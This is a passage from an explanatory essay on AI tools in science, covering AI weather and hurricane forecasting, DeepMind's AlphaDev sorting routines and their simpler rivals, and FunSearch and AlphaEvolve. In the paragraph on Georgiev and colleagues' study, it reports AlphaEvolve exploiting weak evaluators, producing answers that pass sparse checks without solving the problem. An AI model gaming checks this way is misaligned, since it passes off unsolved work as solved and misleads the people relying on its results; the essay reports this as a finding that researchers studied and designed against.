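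When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from FourCastNet's training data, it could still forecast many Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from the same kind of storm in the other ocean. Winter storms at higher latitudes can have equally low pressure, but they did not help because they get their energy in a different way. A network seems able to apply what it has learned to a new place if the physics is similar. This may be why GraphCast could forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a success.

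Newer models have improved on some of this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the French institute Inria and the insurer AXA, tested ensembles on 41 cyclones from 2025. It measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the path each storm took. FGN did better than ENS on about 90 per cent of the storms, and GenCast did better than ENS on 78 per cent. Both also placed the strongest winds within the storm more accurately than ENS. But they forecast peak winds that were too weak, and ENS came closer to the real speeds. The strong storms of 2025 were rare but not unprecedented, so these results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues.

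*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the rare typhoons that turned abruptly, such as Khanun in 2023.

### What GraphCast takes from physics

GraphCast's own code contains no equations for the atmosphere, but it depends on them in two ways. The first is through its training archive, ERA5. Nobody has ever measured the wind at 37 levels above every part of the Pacific, so ECMWF filled such gaps by running a 2016 version of its physics-based model over past decades, using data assimilation to keep the results close to the observations. GraphCast learned from about 57,000 of the resulting reconstructions of the atmosphere, spaced six hours apart. It can forecast better than a physics-based model despite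 learning from one because observations kept correcting the archive, whereas a ten-day forecast gets no corrections after it starts.

The networks inherit faults from the archive they are trained on. ERA5 understates the strongest cyclone winds, so a network that reproduces it perfectly will too. Chalumeau and colleagues found that even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, FGN and GenCast produced storms about as weak as ERA5's.

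GraphCast also needs a physics-based system for every forecast, because its starting state comes from data assimilation. If ECMWF and other centres stopped running their physics-based models, GraphCast would have no input of the kind it was trained on and no new training data. New data matters because versions of GraphCast trained on more recent years were more accurate. Lam and colleagues gave this dependence as a reason why their method "should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional weather forecasting methods".

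Neither form of dependence requires HRES to keep producing ten-day forecasts. A weather service could use physics only to prepare the starting state and a network to produce the forecast. The reasons to keep running full physics-based forecasts are the networks' failures with record-breaking weather and sudden turns, and how the two kinds of model have performed in practice.

### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

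The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025, including one from DeepMind. The best evidence on their performance is the centre's own *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts at 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern North Pacific, it beat the official forecasts and every other model from two to five days ahead. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored DeepMind's paper on the model, but the centre scores all models by the same rules.

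The official forecasts are hard to beat because NHC's forecasters combine many models, which in 2025 included DeepMind's. Earlier press reports had compared DeepMind's model with the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physics-based model, which was easier to beat. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, cited preliminary average errors at five days of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS. But Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the GFS was having its worst season in 20 years at that range. ECMWF's physics-based model came close to DeepMind's at four and five days in the Atlantic.

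DeepMind's model also forecast storms' intensity, or wind strength, well. In the Atlantic it was the best single model and roughly matched the official forecasts, which beat it at 12 and 96 hours. In the eastern Pacific it was the best single model up to two days ahead, but physics-based hurricane models did better after that. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), by ECMWF scientists, confirms the finding that other AI models make storms too weak. DeepMind's model probably did better because DeepMind trained it on expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather data, so it did not have to rely on the weak winds in that data.

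The best-known case is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. About three days before landfall, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). Freedman wrote that forecasters credited the model with letting them reach the "holy grail" of predicting such changes. The season as a whole doesn't support so strong a claim, because official intensity errors in the Atlantic were 40 to 50 per cent above the five-year average for forecasts 60 hours or more ahead, in a year when an unusually large share of the forecasts involved rapid strengthening.

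In August 2026, Google DeepMind published its results in Nature and released the model for anyone to use. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier leading models, a gain DeepMind compares to a decade of normal progress. This is a large advance over individual models, but the lead over NHC's Atlantic forecasts in 2025 was smaller, which shows how much of the gap forecasters can already close by combining models.

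The 2026 season offers less evidence from the Atlantic, where the first hurricane, Isaias, did not form until October. It made landfall near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is little evidence of a model's accuracy, and NHC did not publish its full assessment of the 2025 season until March 2026.

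### AI beside physics

By late 2026, forecasting agencies were using AI models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF runs its own network, AIFS, beside its physics-based system. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), NHC uses AI models from DeepMind, ECMWF and the US National Weather Service. In 2026, NHC also added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models into one. Combining physics-based models with networks makes sense if the two tend to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks tended to miss the same records, so averaging several networks would not remove that weakness. They recommend that governments keep funding both kinds of model.

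People still write the official forecast. Dan Brown, who heads operations at NHC, told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, and that specialists have to judge which ones suit a particular storm. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, said in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that lives and property would be at greater risk without experts to check the tools and explain the danger to the public. Aguirre recommends a similar arrangement. A public agency's decision to keep the tool after testing it in live use is also stronger evidence for the tool argument than a benchmark success.

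Forecasters worry that neural networks are opaque. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told KJZZ that nobody knows why the AI models get a forecast right or wrong. With AlphaFold, a biologist can usually take time to test a doubtful prediction before relying on it, but a forecaster may have only hours to decide whether to warn a city. The version of FourCastNet that forecast a moderate Hurricane Lee gave no sign of its mistake. Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one can reveal a possible error, but it doesn't show which forecast is wrong, since the AI model was right about Isaias and the physics-based model was right about Khanun.

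## What did AlphaDev improve, and could simpler methods have found it?

AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in June 2023, searches for faster ways to do small, routine jobs on a processor. Its best-known results are programs that sort three, four or five numbers. Programmers can check these programs thoroughly because they have so few cases to cover. Three numbers, for example, can arrive in only 13 different orders, counting ties, so a computer can test the program on every one.

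Such tiny sorts matter because programs that sort long lists usually split them into smaller ones. Quicksort, for example, picks one value, moves everything smaller to one side and everything larger to the other, then does the same to each side. This eventually leaves many tiny pieces, which software libraries sort with special routines. Sorting a million items can involve hundreds of thousands of these tiny sorts.

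### A game of adding instructions

A processor works on values held in a few storage slots called registers. Each assembly instruction performs one small operation, such as copying a value from one register to another or comparing two values. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) turned the search for a good sequence of instructions into a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program, and each move adds an instruction to the end. After each move, the computer runs the program on test inputs and gives a reward based on how correct the output is and how fast the program runs. One wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise good program, so a player who moved at random would almost never win.

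AlphaDev is an extension of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which the company had already adapted to matrix multiplication in a system called AlphaTensor. AlphaDev's neural network takes in the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory. It estimates which instructions are worth trying next and how well the game is likely to end. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, focusing mostly on the promising ones, and then chooses a move. The network trains on the finished games to improve its estimates. Training took at most two days.

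Measuring a program's speed takes time, so Mankowitz and colleagues used its length as a substitute where they could. This worked for programs without branches, which are points where the processor jumps to different instructions depending on a result. In those programs, length and running time had a correlation of at least 0.98. Programs that handle lists of varying length need branches, and for lists of up to five numbers the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. For these, the team rewarded measured speed and trained part of the network to predict it. They then had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs AlphaDev generated.

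### The instruction that AlphaDev dropped

The standard way to sort three numbers without branches is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. One such network compares the second and third values, then the first and third, then the first and second. Each step takes four instructions. Loading the values takes three more and storing them another three, for a total of 18, and AlphaDev found a version with 17.

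The first comparison leaves the values *A*, *B* and *C* in registers 1, 2 and 3, with *B* ≤ *C*. The second puts the larger of *A* and *C* in register 3 and the smaller, *m*, in a spare register. The standard program then copies *m* into register 1 and compares *m* with *B*. If *B* ≤ *m*, it puts *B* in register 1 and *m* in register 2. Otherwise it leaves both registers unchanged.

AlphaDev leaves out the copy, so register 1 still holds *A*. If *B* ≤ *m*, this makes no difference, because *B* overwrites register 1. If *B* > *m*, register 1 needs to hold *m*, and it already does, because *m* is either *A* or *C*, and *C* is at least as large as *B*, so *m* must be *A*.

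With the values 9, 4 and 6, for example, *m* is 6. After the second comparison, registers 1 and 3 both hold 9, and the program seems to have lost a number. But 4 is less than 6, so the last step puts 4 in register 1 and 6 in register 2, giving 4, 6, 9. In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) say that the step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". They compare it to AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished expert Go players.

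AlphaDev also found a better method for sorting lists of two, three or four numbers. The usual program checks the length and calls a separate sorting network for each case. If there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's program sorts the first three, then puts the fourth in its place if there is one. AlphaDev's routines for lists of up to three, four and five numbers took 4 to 6 per cent less time than the best human-designed programs.

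### Where the 70 per cent came from

The figure most people saw was DeepMind's reported speed gain of up to 70 per cent for sorting sequences of five numbers. For sequences of more than 250,000, the gain was about 1.7 per cent. Both figures compare AlphaDev's routines with the code they replaced in libc++, the LLVM project's standard library for C++. The library had accepted the new routines by the time the paper came out. Mankowitz and colleagues called this the first change to those routines in over a decade, and estimated that computers run them trillions of times a day.

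The supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues gives results for three kinds of processor and three types of number. The last column below shows the range across all nine combinations.

| Numbers to sort | Instructions in AlphaDev's program | Instructions in the best human program | Time saved against the old library code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 49 to 67% |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 57 to 75% |
| 5 | 42 | 46 | 59 to 79% |
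| 262,144 | – | – | −1 to 3% |

The row for four numbers explains the large figure. AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the known program, yet the library's routine took less than half as long as before. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than AlphaDev's shortcuts, probably from removing the branches in the old library code. Processors guess which way a branch will go so that they can start work early, and they lose time when they guess wrong, which happens often with numbers in random order.

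Programmers already knew about this advantage. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues reported significant speed-ups from using branchless sorting networks for the smallest pieces in quicksort. The library's maintainers could have achieved most of the 70 per cent improvement years earlier, without AI. Nobody had changed the routines for a decade, probably more because they were neglected than because they couldn't be improved.

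AlphaDev's speed gain almost disappears on long lists because sorting very short sequences takes up only a small part of the total time. On an Intel processor, the new code saved 4.8 of the 6.8 nanoseconds spent per number when sorting five whole numbers, but only 0.6 of 61.4 when sorting 262,144. Across the nine combinations tested, the average saving on the longest lists was about 1 per cent, and the new code was slower in one. The 1.7 per cent that DeepMind quoted was the second-best of the nine results.

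DeepMind stated the scope of both figures, but its announcement also said AlphaDev had surpassed algorithms "honed by scientists and engineers over decades". The Decoder's *AlphaDev could become AlphaFold for coding* repeated the claim for a wider audience. AlphaDev's lead over the best human methods was a few per cent on very short lists, but a reader could easily conclude that AI had made sorting in general 70 per cent faster than those methods.

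The announcement also included a result on hashing that is not in the Nature paper. Hashing turns a piece of data, such as a user name, into a number that the computer uses to find the matching record. AlphaDev found a hashing routine that was 30 per cent faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in Abseil, another widely used library. A hash function is harder to check than a small sort because it should rarely give two inputs the same number, and engineers can test this only on samples of the possible sets of inputs.

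### Other ways to find the same saving

Within days of the announcement, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted a conversation with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. He gave it the standard program for sorting three numbers and asked it to look for instructions that could be removed. It suggested removing the same copy instruction that AlphaDev had left out. This was a single demonstration by someone who knew the answer, and his prompt supplied a working program only one instruction longer than AlphaDev's. Still, with that help, GPT-4 found the step that DeepMind had compared to move 37.

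In July, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a short routine in ordinary C++ for sorting three numbers. In an online test, AlphaDev's routine took about 6 per cent longer.

DeepMind's own paper compared the methods more systematically. The team built a version of AlphaDev with no neural network, which made random changes to a program and usually kept the ones that helped. It failed to find the best routines when it started from an empty program. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev at sorting three, four and five numbers and used less computing power.

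Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* ("kernels" are small sorting routines), then showed that a search without learning could succeed starting from an empty program. Their method tracks what each partial program does to every possible order of the input. Three different numbers have six possible orders, and a finished program must turn all six into the sorted one. The number of distinct arrangements that remain therefore measures a partial program's progress. The search extends the most promising programs first, keeps only one of any group that behave identically, and discards those that fall behind.

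| Time to find a program | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| DeepMind's random search, given a working program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 6 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack's search | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

Ullrich and Hack could not rerun AlphaDev because its code was not public, so they took its times from DeepMind. The comparison favours AlphaDev in one respect, because it ran on a cluster of Google's specialised chips while their search ran on what they call a standard notebook. They also proved that no program built from the same kinds of instruction can sort four numbers in fewer instructions than the known program, which is why AlphaDev had failed to improve on it.

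Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three numbers and timed them all. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test, while AlphaDev's took 6.7 and a simple routine they had written by hand took 6.6. Inside a full quicksort, the running times of these three programs differed by less than 4 per cent. An ordinary sorting network that used the processor's minimum and maximum instructions took 5.3 milliseconds. AlphaDev could not have found that network because the designers of its game had not included those instructions.

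Ullrich and Hack tested their programs only on lists without repeated numbers and wrongly argued that this was enough. If the last test in AlphaDev's shortened program were *B* < *m* instead of *B* ≤ *m*, the program would still sort all six orders of three different numbers, but it would turn 3, 2, 2 into 3, 2, 3. Some of the 5,602 programs have this fault, and the fastest may be one of them. DeepMind's tests included ties. Adding ties to Ullrich and Hack's search would roughly double the number of cases for three numbers and more than quadruple it for five, which would probably narrow the gap in search time without closing it. The proof for four numbers still holds, because a program that fails to sort different numbers is incorrect however it handles ties.

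### Did AlphaDev start from nothing?

AlphaDev's defenders can reply that all these methods had help. GPT-4 and the random search began with a working program, and Ullrich and Hack knew from DeepMind's paper that shorter programs existed. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, praised AlphaDev in a commentary published with that paper. According to Nature Asia, he considered the method powerful because it can learn from a reward alone, without examples, and called it an important step towards producing fast programs with little expert intervention.

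The reply is partly right. Ullrich and Hack tried several existing program-search tools, and none could sort four numbers, even in a week. Their own search succeeded because they built in knowledge of sorting, such as counting the remaining arrangements, which wouldn't help with most other tasks. AlphaDev had human help too, including rules requiring it to read memory in order and forbidding two comparisons in a row, but its basic method carried over to new tasks. It found a routine for unpacking numbers from Google's data format that was about three times as fast as the open-source version. On programs with branches, it also beat the random search, even when that search started from a good program. Learning may well have been necessary there, though nobody has tried a search as carefully designed as Ullrich and Hack's on those problems.

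AlphaDev's shortcuts also helped people find further improvements. *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (2024) shows that all its savings on sorting networks follow one general pattern, and uses that pattern to shorten the best known programs for networks of up to 128 inputs, whereas AlphaDev had stopped at eight. People found the pattern, but they might not have looked for it without AlphaDev's examples.

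AlphaDev supports the argument for tool AI as a clear case of useful work without general agency. People chose the routine, the permitted instructions and the tests, then translated the results into C++ and submitted them for review. It is much weaker evidence of a major advance, because the new part saves little time even on the jobs it was designed for. If a hand-written search can do as well, people who want to avoid AGI lose nothing, since such a search is even easier to control than AlphaDev. But we could then learn little from the sorting result about how much narrow AI adds to programmers' existing software.

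## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve make discoveries?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs, as AlphaDev does, but a large language model writes the candidates. Language models often write code that doesn't work, so both systems run every candidate and score it with an evaluator. A person writes the evaluator and supplies a starting program, which can be very poor. A database keeps a varied set of programs, including the best ones, and the system puts some of them in the next prompt for the language model to improve. The method works only on problems where a computer can check an answer much more easily than anyone can find one.

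### One round of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch mainly on the cap set problem, which the mathematician Terence Tao once described as perhaps his favourite open question. Each point is a list of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. For example, 000, 001 and 002 lie on a line, and so do 012, 120 and 201. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

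A small case with three digits, and so 27 points, shows how the loop works. People write a fixed part of the program, called the skeleton, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless that would complete a line. The language model may rewrite only the function that sets the priorities. In the starting version every point has the same priority, so the skeleton goes through them in numerical order. It adds 000 and 001, rejects 002, and finishes with the eight points that contain only 0s and 1s. The evaluator confirms that no three are on a line and gives a score of 8.

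The next prompt gives the language model this function and an instruction to write a better one. Suppose the model writes three. One crashes, and the evaluator discards it. Another gives priority to points with few zeros, so the skeleton picks the eight points made of 1s and 2s and scores 8 again. The third gives priority to points whose last digit is the remainder when the sum of the squares of the first two digits is divided by 3. With this function, the skeleton finds nine points, the most possible with three digits. The database keeps both working functions, and the next prompt might list them in order of score, with an instruction to write a third that continues the series.

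A real search takes far longer, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues generated about a million programs for their results. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre idea, FunSearch divides its programs into groups called islands. Every four hours it deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a surviving one. It favours short programs as well as high-scoring ones when selecting programs for a prompt.

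### Cap sets and bin packing

With eight digits there are 6,561 points, and the starting function in the example would find a cap set of 256. The largest previously known cap set had 496 points. FunSearch found one with 512, although only four of 140 runs reached it. The low success rate doesn't weaken the result, because a computer can check the set. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third point is not also in it.

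FunSearch outputs a short program, which people can read and learn from. This helped with the related question of how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of digits increases. Mathematicians measure this growth by the limit of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*), where *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set with *n* digits, and had shown that it lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed that its program treated the 12 digits as four groups of three and had a symmetry within each group. They told FunSearch to look only for solutions with this kind of symmetry, which made much larger cases manageable and raised the lower bound to 2.2202. They call this the largest improvement in 20 years, though it closed less than half of one per cent of the gap.

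FunSearch also found rules for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The usual rule, best fit, puts an item wherever it leaves the least space. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 35 left and another has 70. Best fit would put it in the first bin and leave a gap of 5, which few later items could fill, while a rule like FunSearch's would put it in the second and leave a more useful gap of 40.

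Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. On the smallest problems in a standard benchmark, best fit used 5.81 per cent more and FunSearch's rule used 5.30 per cent more. On 100,000 items with sizes drawn from a distribution that resembles many real scheduling jobs, best fit used 3.79 per cent more and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. These items were simulated, and FunSearch had developed its rule on others from the same distribution, so a company with a different mix of items might gain less.

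### What AlphaEvolve added

DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, hundreds of lines, any language |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
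| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, and larger ones don't help | Large, and better ones help |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Also background on the problem and test results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve originally used two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. To save time, it can run easy tests first and drop the programs that fail them before running harder tests. Scoring programs on several measures can help even when users care about only one, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the language model more ideas to combine.

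In most of its work on mathematics, AlphaEvolve looks for a program that searches for a good answer. Each program starts with the best answer found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score depends on how much it improves that answer. A single slow call to the language model can then produce a program that quickly searches through millions of candidates. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

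### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, *A* and *B*, takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

*p* = *a*₁₁ × (*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *q* = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂) × *b*₂₂.

Adding *p* and *q* gives *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. Strassen's method saves a multiplication because it reuses both in other entries.

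The method still works if the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. If a method needs *s* multiplications for 4×4 matrices, then repeating it on matrices with *n* rows, where *n* is a power of 4, takes

*n*^(log₄ *s*)

multiplications. The exponent is about 2.8074 for 49 and 2.7925 for 48. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the method with 48 needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications.

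AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers (those that include the square root of −1). It started from a standard program that gradually adjusts a trial method to reduce its error, and improved the program through 15 successive changes. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers, so that a successful method would be exact. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 sizes of matrix, but for two 3×3 matrices it only matched the best known count, 23.

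DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in a kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods use fewer than 49 but require *a* × *b* to equal *b* × *a*. This is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so these methods don't work when applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For example, *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) gives a formula of this kind that uses 46 multiplications for 4×4 matrices.

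Mathematicians soon improved on AlphaEvolve's result. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that uses only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives another version with smaller rounding errors. According to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, 48 multiplications is still the record for both complex numbers and fractions, though few experts believe it is the minimum.

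AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier. A MathOverflow question, *number fields in fast matrix multiplication*, cites a 2024 paper by I. E. Kaporin whose abstract seems to claim the same result, though the person asking had not been able to read the full paper. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) proves that a complex method of Kaporin's has no equivalent in real numbers, while AlphaEvolve's does, which suggests that the two methods are different.

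The practical gain is small. One step of the new method uses 48 multiplications instead of 49, a saving of about 2 per cent, but needs more additions. The version by Dumas and colleagues has 315 additions and simple scalings, while two rounds of Strassen's original method have 198 additions. For large blocks, an addition takes much less time than a multiplication, so the new method could still be faster, but by no more than about 2 per cent at each step.

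### Sixty-seven problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements were small. For example, mathematicians knew how to arrange 592 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593.

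*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. Terence Tao was one of the four authors. Another, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had helped build AlphaEvolve, so the study isn't independent, but it reports every problem the team tried, including the failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The authors think experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that each problem usually took no more than a few hours to set up.

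The team also looked for constructions that would work for infinitely many cases. One problem was to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions that was slightly smaller than the best known one. A second Google system, Deep Think, proved it correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so people had to check it.

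AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators, a behavior that Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a problem requires a curve that never falls below zero, but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points along it. A program can then get a high score without solving the problem, by producing a curve that dips below zero between those points. The researchers had to design their evaluators carefully and watch for such loopholes. Some evaluators also gave too little guidance. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders than it would have with a count of those that touched.

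Expert advice made a large difference. In one experiment, the team asked AlphaEvolve for a small set of points in a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is a square number. Every point in the plane had to lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. With no hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about *q* × log *q* points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve made progress immediately and eventually found several such sets. Researchers couldn't give this hint for a new problem, because they wouldn't know that a better answer existed.

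Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when an expert in the problem used it. It did best on results within reach of current mathematics that people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. The researchers thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### Google's own figures

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to save computing power, though outsiders can't check the company's figures. The largest saving was in assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula of a few lines for choosing machines. Novikov and colleagues measured its effect after Google put it into use, and report that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of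 the company's computing resources worldwide. Google preferred the formula to a system trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and correct it.

AlphaEvolve also made a routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster on average, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. As with AlphaDev's sorting routines, the overall gain was small, here because the routine accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve made another routine, which language models use to process text, 32 per cent faster. People confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

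Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, an update from May 2026, reports a much wider range of uses. AlphaEvolve cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. In two days, it also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken months. Outside computing, it improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. It also enabled another AI model to find workable solutions to over 88 per cent of power-grid problems, up from 14 per cent. The logistics company FM Logistic reported routes that were 10.4 per cent more efficient.

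The update lists successes but doesn't mention how many attempts failed or whether a simpler method would have done as well. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, praising a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that AlphaEvolve designed for the company's next AI chip. Novikov and colleagues had described AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a chip more modestly, saying that it removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit and that other design software independently found the same saving.

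### How much does the evolution contribute?

AlphaEvolve combines a strong language model, a careful evaluator, expert advice and evolutionary search, and its successes don't show which of these matters most. Novikov and colleagues tested the parts by removing one at a time on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. The results were clearly worse when they kept giving the language model the original program, so that it could not build on earlier successes. They were also worse without background information in the prompt and, on the matrix task, with only a small language model.

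Outsiders can't repeat these tests because DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code. As *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out, they can compare other systems only with DeepMind's published results. Several groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one of them and reports that it beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem with three different language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also with a much smaller open model when it ran for longer. Success on that problem therefore doesn't depend on Gemini or on details that only DeepMind knows.

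Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) went further in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* and asked whether such problems need evolution at all. They tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Repeated sampling asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sampling in rounds also shows the model earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and gave each method $20 per problem. Risi works at Sakana, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so they had little reason to want ShinkaEvolve to do badly.

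| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points placed to avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

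Higher is better in all four rows. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

These results don't show that DeepMind's own tests were wrong. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, a newer model than the ones in AlphaEvolve, which may have made up for a weaker search. They also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem. On the touching spheres, one of the two tasks in DeepMind's tests, AlphaEvolve was far ahead of every other method. It probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, but evolution may also help more on problems where a good answer must be built up gradually. But ShinkaEvolve did worse than both simple methods there, so evolution alone was not enough on a small budget.

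How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles towards the centre. With those hints, it reached its best published result in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it did so in only one of three. Gideoni and colleagues also rewrote the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower numbers are better, so the programs could search a wider class of functions. AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three other methods had reached the same figure. With the new formulation, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

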